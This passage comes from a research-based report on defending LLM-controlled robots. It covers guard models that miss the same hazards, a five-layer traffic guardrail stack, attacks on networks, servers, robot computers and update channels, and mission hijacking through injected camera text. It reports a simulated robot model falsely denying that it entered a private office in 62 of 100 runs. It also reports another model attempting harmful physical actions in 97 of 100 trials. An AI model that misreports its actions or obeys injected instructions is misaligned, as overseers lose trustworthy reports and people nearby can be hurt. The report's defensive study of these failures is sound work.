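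Karne then combined guards in pairs, using these four and three monitors that read Gemma's internal activity. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two guards missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. Karne focused on 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single guard missed 153 of them and the best pair missed 108, but the pair also raised more false alarms (1.8% versus 1%). When Karne allowed the single guard 1.8% as well, it missed 116, so most of the pair's apparent gain came from flagging requests more readily. When all seven monitors shared a 1% limit on false alarms, each had to be more lenient, and together they missed 184.

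Both the model and the guards seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne altered Qwen3Guard's internal activity the way blunter wording would, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of answered requests, up from 26%.

Retraining the guard worked better than adding a second layer. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, and its catch rate on the harmful indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%. The retrained guard flagged only 1.1% of harmless indirect requests, but it flagged 9% of harmless questions with violent words, such as how to kill a computer process, up from 0.4%. A robot maker could apply the same method to warehouse orders, although Karne tested only single requests in English.

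Robocurve's robot-arm trials of September 2026, called RoboHarm, fit this pattern. Claude Fable 5.1 made 20 of the 22 refusals in 300 trials, all on one task. It was told to stab the object that was not the bread, which was a baby doll. According to Popular AI, it never refused in its other 80 trials. Some of the orders in those trials did not mention the danger. For example, one was to pour two containers into the same cup, and the containers were labeled bleach and ammonia, which produce toxic fumes when mixed.

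Downing (2026) reported in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* that GPT-6 Astra attempted a harmful action in 97 of its 100 trials, completed 60 trials and refused twice. MolmoAct2 completed only 6, mostly because it was clumsy, so its low score isn't evidence of caution.

RoboHarm did not include separate guards. A text guard would probably have caught the order to stab something, which Claude refused anyway, and might well have let through the order about the two containers. The trials used five scenes with one wording each. Repeating an order twenty times shows how consistently a model treats it, but five orders are too few to estimate how often the model would refuse hazardous orders in general.

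### Five layers beside the road

Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, tested a larger stack, built for road traffic rather than robots. Their system, Guarded-V2X, protects a language model that summarises traffic messages and advises operators. Light checks can run on roadside units or in vehicles and larger models on edge or regional servers, much like the split between a robot and a server. They tested the combined layers on simulated messages.

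The five layers are a text filter, a small classifier, a fixed answer format, a restriction to approved documents, and a group of judges that vote on the final decision. The table shows how many malicious messages got through as Dewangan and Msahli added layers.

| Active layers | Type of attack | Malicious messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | 100% |
| Safety instructions to the model | Direct | 96.2% |
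| Filter and answer format | Direct | 60.3% |
| Filter, classifier and answer format | Direct | 57.2% |
| All five, with an adjusted threshold | In two steps | 0% |

The last row, where the rate drops to zero, uses a different kind of attack, one with two steps, and the size of the improvement is unclear. In one passage, Dewangan and Msahli report that models without any guard accepted only 0.6% of these attacks, or 3 out of 500, and a difference between 3 and 0 could easily be chance. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate for some unguarded models is over 40%, which would make the improvement large.

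The classifier's contribution is just as uncertain. In a separate calibration test, it missed 2 to 7% of attacks. If its misses had been independent of the other layers' misses, adding it should have cut the acceptance rate from 60% to about 4% or less. The table shows 57%, but the paper's text gives 7.3% for the filter and classifier together.

Dewangan and Msahli calculate the chance that an attack gets past every layer by multiplying the chances for each layer. They acknowledge that this assumes the layers fail independently and gives the most optimistic answer, because a disguised message that gets past the classifier may also weaken later layers.

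### Why guards miss the same hazards

Language-model guards tend to miss the same hazards partly because they learn from much of the same public text and often from similar collections of harmful prompts. Karne and Balaji suggest that the guards in their study missed implied harm because they were built for chat, where people who want something harmful usually state it. A hazard that is rare in the training data is likely to be difficult for every guard trained on it.

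The two guards' misses may overlap even more when the robot's small guard is distilled from the server's large one. For example, the Llama Guard teacher and its Qwen student missed 26% and 29% of harmful prompts, respectively. Both would miss about 8% of the prompts if their misses were independent, but 26% if the student missed every prompt its teacher missed.

Guards that receive the same camera image are all exposed to anything wrong or misleading in it. In the household benchmark, adding the image weakened both Llama Guard and EMBGuard, although different developers built them.

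Several checks can also depend on the same rules. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) describes a robot safety system with three gates, which review the task, each action and each step the robot cannot undo. All three gates and the planner follow the same safety policy. The system reduced harm with all six models Huang tested, in simulation and on real robots. But if the policy omits a hazard, the extra gates may add no protection against it.

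A guard may also depend on the robot's own report, which can be false. In simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. A server guard that relied on this report would have repeated the error, while one that used a door sensor could have caught it.

### Which differences help

The best evidence for combining different kinds of layer comes from systems that pair fixed rules with a language model. Yang's results support this pairing, as does the browser system that Lan and Kaul tested, where fixed rules stopped nearly all the attacks that a filter and a language model had let through. Evidence from robots is weaker, since adding a learned ranking to the shield on the simulated arm made no clear difference to collisions.

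A second board helps protect against random hardware faults even if it is identical to the first, as long as it has its own power supply and memory. Moving one guard to a server helps in the same way, because a crash on the robot does not disable the server. Neither arrangement corrects a wrong judgement if both computers run the same model.

Results are mixed for guards that read different signals from the same model. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that combining a text classifier with a monitor of the model's internal activity reduced errors in chat systems. Karne found little benefit from such pairs when the total number of false alarms stayed the same. Both findings may be correct, since Karne looked specifically at harmful requests that the model was willing to answer.

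Separate sources of information, such as a ceiling camera or the warehouse's stock list, are promising but less tested. Yang, Karne, and Karne and Balaji each gave all their text-reading guards the same text, so their results do not show how much a separate source of information would reduce the overlap.

A robot maker can measure how much protection a second layer adds by running both guards on the same hazardous orders and counting how many both miss. To be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 0.5%, the maker needs to test about 600 varied hazards without a joint miss. The result applies only to the versions tested, and a guard on someone else's server can change without notice. In Yang's study, the provider used an older model than the one requested to answer 50 of 112 batches for one judge.

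## What happens when an attacker controls one layer

How much protection remains after an attack depends on which part the attacker controls and how much authority that part has over the others.

The table covers a cart with a shield on its main computer and a separate safety controller. The evidence comes from security disclosures about commercial robots and from software tests of single guards, so predictions of what the remaining layers would do are based mostly on their design.

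| What the attacker controls | What the attacker could cause | What still limits the cart | How staff could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network link | Lost, late, repeated or forged messages | Shield and safety controller | Invalid signatures, repeated messages, missing heartbeats |
| Edge server | False verdicts for the whole fleet | Shield and safety controller, unless the server can mute them | Wrong answers to test orders |
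| Robot's main computer | Any motion the safety controller permits, and false reports | Safety controller | Cameras in the building contradict the cart's reports |
| Update channel | A sabotaged guard or rule on every cart | Parts that take no updates from that channel | Software that differs from the approved version |

### The network link

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi network could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), the robot's messages also carried no cryptographic proof of who had sent them, so an attacker on the local network could cut off the real operator. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked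 robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) found no reported fix for either flaw. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had already listed three other flaws in the robot, one of them critical.

Signing messages lets the receiver check who sent them and whether they were changed. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks that the tag matches. Without the key, an attacker who changes "block" to "allow" can't produce a matching tag. A plain checksum detects accidental damage but not forgery, because anyone who changes the message can compute a new checksum.

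An attacker can record a signed "allow" and send it again, and the signature will still be valid. To prevent this, the sender puts a sequence number inside the signed part, and the cart rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. This works only if the cart still has that last number after a crash. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) raise the same problem in *AuthGuard-R* for signed missions, which can become valid again if a robot restores an old copy of its records. They recommend counters that can only go up or a record on another trusted computer.

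An attacker can also delay a genuine message. With a freshness limit of 300 milliseconds, an "allow" can arrive almost that late and still be accepted. By then, the cart and a person walking towards it may be almost a metre closer than the server's image showed. If the attacker blocks all messages, the watchdog triggers the fallback, as it would in an ordinary outage, so staff may not be able to tell which has happened. A message with a correct checksum but a wrong signature is a clearer sign of tampering, because accidental damage would normally invalidate both.

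Robot researchers have paid little attention to the network and the software that passes messages between a robot's programs. Only 2 of the 61 defences in the survey by Liu and colleagues cover this layer. The survey also cites work showing that stored keys and settings can remain exposed in ROS 2, a common robot software framework, even with its security features on. A database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched in December lists 255 flaws specific to robots. Attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network without a login or any action by the user. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of the 255 have a confirmed fix.

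### The edge server

An attacker who controls the server can also use its keys, so every false verdict carries a valid signature. The signature proves which computer sent the verdict, but not that the verdict is right.

If the server can only add limits, an attacker who controls it can halt the fleet by sending "block" to every cart. At 30 seconds per reset, one worker needs 50 minutes to restart 100 carts, and the attacker can halt them again immediately. Staff would have to disconnect the server before resetting the carts, which would then finish their approved steps slowly under their own shields.

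The attacker could instead answer "allow" to every order. Each cart would still stay within its own limits, but the server would no longer block hazardous orders. With the pair of independent guards from the previous section, the number of hazardous orders that get through would rise from 5 to 100 in 1,000, because only the robot's guard would still work. A cart with no semantic guard of its own would deliver the drum to the heater while keeping to a safe speed.

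An attacker who controls the server is far more dangerous if the server can mute a robot's protection. In a design like NVIDIA's forklift system, a false "mute" command could switch off the forklift's protection while a worker is in the trailer. A permission that expires after 300 milliseconds would not help, because the attacker could use the server to keep renewing it. A safety island would not help either if the attacker controlled the perception software that feeds it events. Before muting its protection, the forklift would need to check a condition that the server can't influence, such as a switch at the trailer door. It would also need a low speed limit whenever its protection is off. These measures would still not detect a worker already inside the trailer.

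#### Separate keys and attestation

Separate keys limit the damage from one stolen key. James (2026) reported in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* that a digital certificate from one Shark vacuum could command other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon cloud region. In 24 hours, the researcher who found the flaw saw replies linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. That many machines might have been exposed, but the figure doesn't measure actual attacks. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the problem in its cloud service in July 2026.

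These were household machines connected to a distant cloud, but a warehouse operator can make the same mistake. Each cart should have its own key, which works only for that cart's messages. The server should have one key for signing verdicts and no access to the keys for software updates or new missions. Then an attacker who takes over the server can still sign false verdicts for every cart but can't replace the carts' software.

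Attestation gives evidence of which software a computer is running. As the server starts, a security chip records a fingerprint of each program. A monitoring computer then sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprints with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer. If the fingerprints match the approved list, the server started with approved software.

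That software may still contain a flaw, and an attacker may be able to take over a program after start-up without changing its fingerprint. The chips can have flaws too. Anthropic's Claude models found one, now patched, in Caliptra, an open-source design for such chips. Liu and colleagues list attestation as future research, so there is little evidence of how well it works on robots.

Staff can also test the server by sending it a hazardous order every hour without telling any cart to carry it out. This will soon expose a server that allows everything, but probably not an attacker who falsified a single verdict. A record of the server's decisions on a separate computer could help staff investigate afterwards.

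### The robot's main computer

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the Unitree G1 EDU humanoid robot. Each could give an attacker full control of the computer that runs the robot's movements, and one attack could begin from Bluetooth range, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree's cloud service contributed to the weakness because it gave out a robot's key without checking that the requesting account owned the robot.

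Unitree added the missing check in July, before the disclosure. The Hacker News could not confirm at the time which firmware version fixed the flaws on the robot itself. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree then released firmware on 1 September that is said to block the attack, but that Laflamme had not tested it. Nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect other Unitree robots.

A guard on the robot's computer would offer no protection against an attacker who controls that computer, because the attacker could switch it off, change its limits or send commands to the motors without it. A shield on that computer would fail in the same way. Its mathematics would still be correct, but nothing would force commands to pass through it. The attacker could also make the computer ignore a "block" from the server.

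The cart's safety controller could still cut the motor power when the scanner detected someone. With its own wheel sensor, it could also enforce a speed limit. It could not keep the drum away from the heater, because it has no information about either. A humanoid is harder to protect because, if an attacker controls the program that keeps it upright, the only dependable way to stop the robot is to cut its power and let it fall.

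Putting the safety controller on separate hardware keeps it independent only if the main computer can't rewrite its program. For example, the controller might accept a new program only through a port inside a locked case. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) describes a flaw in software for industrial controllers that affects 26 products, 13 of which have fixes. An attacker who can reach an industrial controller over a network can take it over if its software has a flaw like this, whether or not it is a safety controller.

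An attacker who controls a robot cart's main computer can make it report anything, so staff need another source of information. If the cart reports a speed of 0.5 metres per second but drives at 1.5, its reported position will be wrong by 2 metres after two seconds, and a ceiling camera can detect the error. The server can then stop the cart only through a receiver wired to the safety controller, because any message to the main computer would go to the attacker.

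### The update channel

An attacker who controls the update channel can change the guards on every cart, and restarting the carts will not undo the change. The change may also be hard to find. Liu and colleagues describe backdoors, which attackers plant in a model during training and later trigger with particular words, objects or situations. A guard with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test and still approve one kind of hazardous order.

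In July 2026, the US government restricted the sale of Chinese humanoid robots. *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности* (Antipov, 2026) lists substituted updates among the government's fears about these robots. Those fears are not evidence that anyone has substituted an update.

As a defence, the maker usually signs each update, and the cart rejects anything without a valid signature. This fails if someone steals the signing key or changes the software before the maker signs it. Requiring signatures from two people, with keys on separate computers, makes theft harder. The cart should also refuse older versions, since an old update with a known flaw still has a valid signature, but staff then can't return to the previous version if a new one works badly.

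Installing updates in stages limits crude sabotage. If a company updates 5 of its 100 carts and tests them with hazardous orders, it will catch a guard that approves everything before the other 95 receive it. But a backdoor that waits for its trigger will pass the tests and reach all 100. Only parts outside the update channel, such as a safety controller that staff update by hand, would then still work as intended. Closing the channel is a poor solution because the carts would keep every flaw that their maker had already fixed.

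### Safe actions that nobody authorised

A robot can obey all its safety limits and still do something that nobody with authority asked for. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a hospital robot with orders to take medicine to Station 101. Its camera reads a printed notice that redirects deliveries to Station 103. The new route is safe, so a safety guard has no reason to block it, but the operator never changed the destination. They call this "safety-compliant mission hijacking" and define it with three values, each either 0 or 1:

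hijacked = executable × safe × (1 − authorised)

Their system, AuthGuard-R, adds a second gate that checks authority. Software turns the operator's request into a structured mission, which names the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects, places and numerical limits. The mission also has an expiry time and a one-time number. The operator confirms and signs it. Before each action, the gate compares the action with the signed mission using fixed rules, and the robot acts only if the safety gate also accepts:

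execute = authorised AND safe

Every piece of information is labeled with its source. Text from the camera can help the planner describe a corridor, but it can't change the destination. Each mission names the robot it is for, so any other robot will reject it. Riskier actions need more signatures.

This gate could also limit an attacker who controls the server running the planner, if the gate runs on the cart and the signing key stays with the operator. The attacker could propose any plan, but the cart would not take the drum anywhere outside the signed mission.

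The first test used 11 unauthorised actions that the researchers had designed to be physically safe. The safety gate alone accepted all 11. Both gates together rejected all 11 and accepted all seven legitimate actions. Because the researchers chose attacks that the safety gate would accept, the result shows that unauthorised actions can pass that gate, but not how often real attacks would.

The second test used two language models as planners and tried to change their missions through untrusted text, such as camera readings.

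| Planner | Wording of the attack | Trials with an unauthorised action | Rejected by AuthGuard-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adapted to the planner's replies | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adapted to the planner's replies | 36 of 60 | 36 |

AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorised actions, even though Qwen produced almost four times as many as Claude. That is good evidence that the gate does not depend on a cautious planner. But the trials repeated only six kinds of attack. The gate rejected none of the seven legitimate actions, but with so few, the true rate of false stops could still be as high as 35%. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet tested the system in a robot simulator or on a real robot.

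The gate can also enforce a badly written mission. In an early run, it wrongly let a robot return to base because the mission didn't require the battery to be low. Its guarantees hold only if no attacker controls the gate, its clock or its keys, so on a captured main computer it would be no safer than any other guard.

#### A gate that checks for hazards

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which also checks a command before the robot acts. A language model looks for hazards in the command itself, in the surroundings and in what is known about the person the robot serves. These hazards include harm an action could cause later, such as a fire from a drum left by a heater. SafeGate matches each hazard to a handwritten template of precautions. It then uses fixed rules to decide whether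 to authorise the command, reject it or ask a person for more information.

On a benchmark of 230 tasks, SafeGate authorised 92.8% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones. RoboGuard authorised 74.7% of the safe commands and 39% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o on its own authorised no unsafe commands but only 51.8% of the safe ones. The comparison may favour SafeGate, because its developers wrote the first templates and supplied the benchmark. SafeGate asked for more information on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91% for GPT-4o.

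SafeGate does not check who gave a command, so a stranger's order to take the medicine to Station 103 could pass because it is harmless. AuthGuard-R would reject that order, but its authority check would accept a signed mission to leave the drum by the heater. A cart that takes spoken orders in a busy building needs to check both who gave the order and whether it is safe.

### Forced stops

After an authorised command breaks a safety condition, SafeGate halts the robot and rejects all further actions, so a mistaken planner can't override the halt. This also helps an attacker who wants to keep the robot from working, which security engineers call an attack on availability. Such an attack can also endanger people, for example if a cart stops in a fire door.

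In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) found in simulation that false safety warnings could make language models stop or stall a robot. They found that telling the models to be more sceptical also weakened the models' response to real hazards. They recommend remedies outside the language model, such as checking who is speaking before the words reach it.

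One remedy is for the cart to slow down while another component checks the warning. From its normal speed, the cart can stop in 0.75 metres. If it slows to 0.5 metres per second and a check confirms the warning after one second, it stops after 0.92 metres, only 17 centimetres farther. If a person has to confirm the warning and takes five seconds, the cart travels 2.9 metres before stopping. The shield would still stop it for a visible person, but the cart might drive into a chemical spill that its sensors can't detect.

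Cross-checking compares the warning with a separate source. For example, a report of an overheating motor should agree with the motor's temperature sensor. Two warnings through the same microphone should count as one source, since one person could have produced both. However, the cart could dismiss a true warning because no sensor covers the hazard, as may happen when a worker shouts about a gas leak in an aisle without a gas sensor.

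A limit on repeated stops can keep false warnings from halting the cart all day. After three unconfirmed warnings in ten minutes, for example, the cart could slow down and call a supervisor instead of stopping for the next one. But the fourth warning may be real, and an attacker could trigger the first three on purpose to keep the cart from stopping for it. The limit should therefore never apply to the stop buttons, the scanner or the shield.

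Stop commands also need different rules depending on how they arrive. A button on the cart should work for anyone, because a person in danger has no time to log in, and whoever misuses it has to be at the cart and can stop only that one. A stop command sent over the network can stop a whole fleet from a distance, so it should carry a signature. A worker whose remote control has lost its signing key would have to use the button on the cart.
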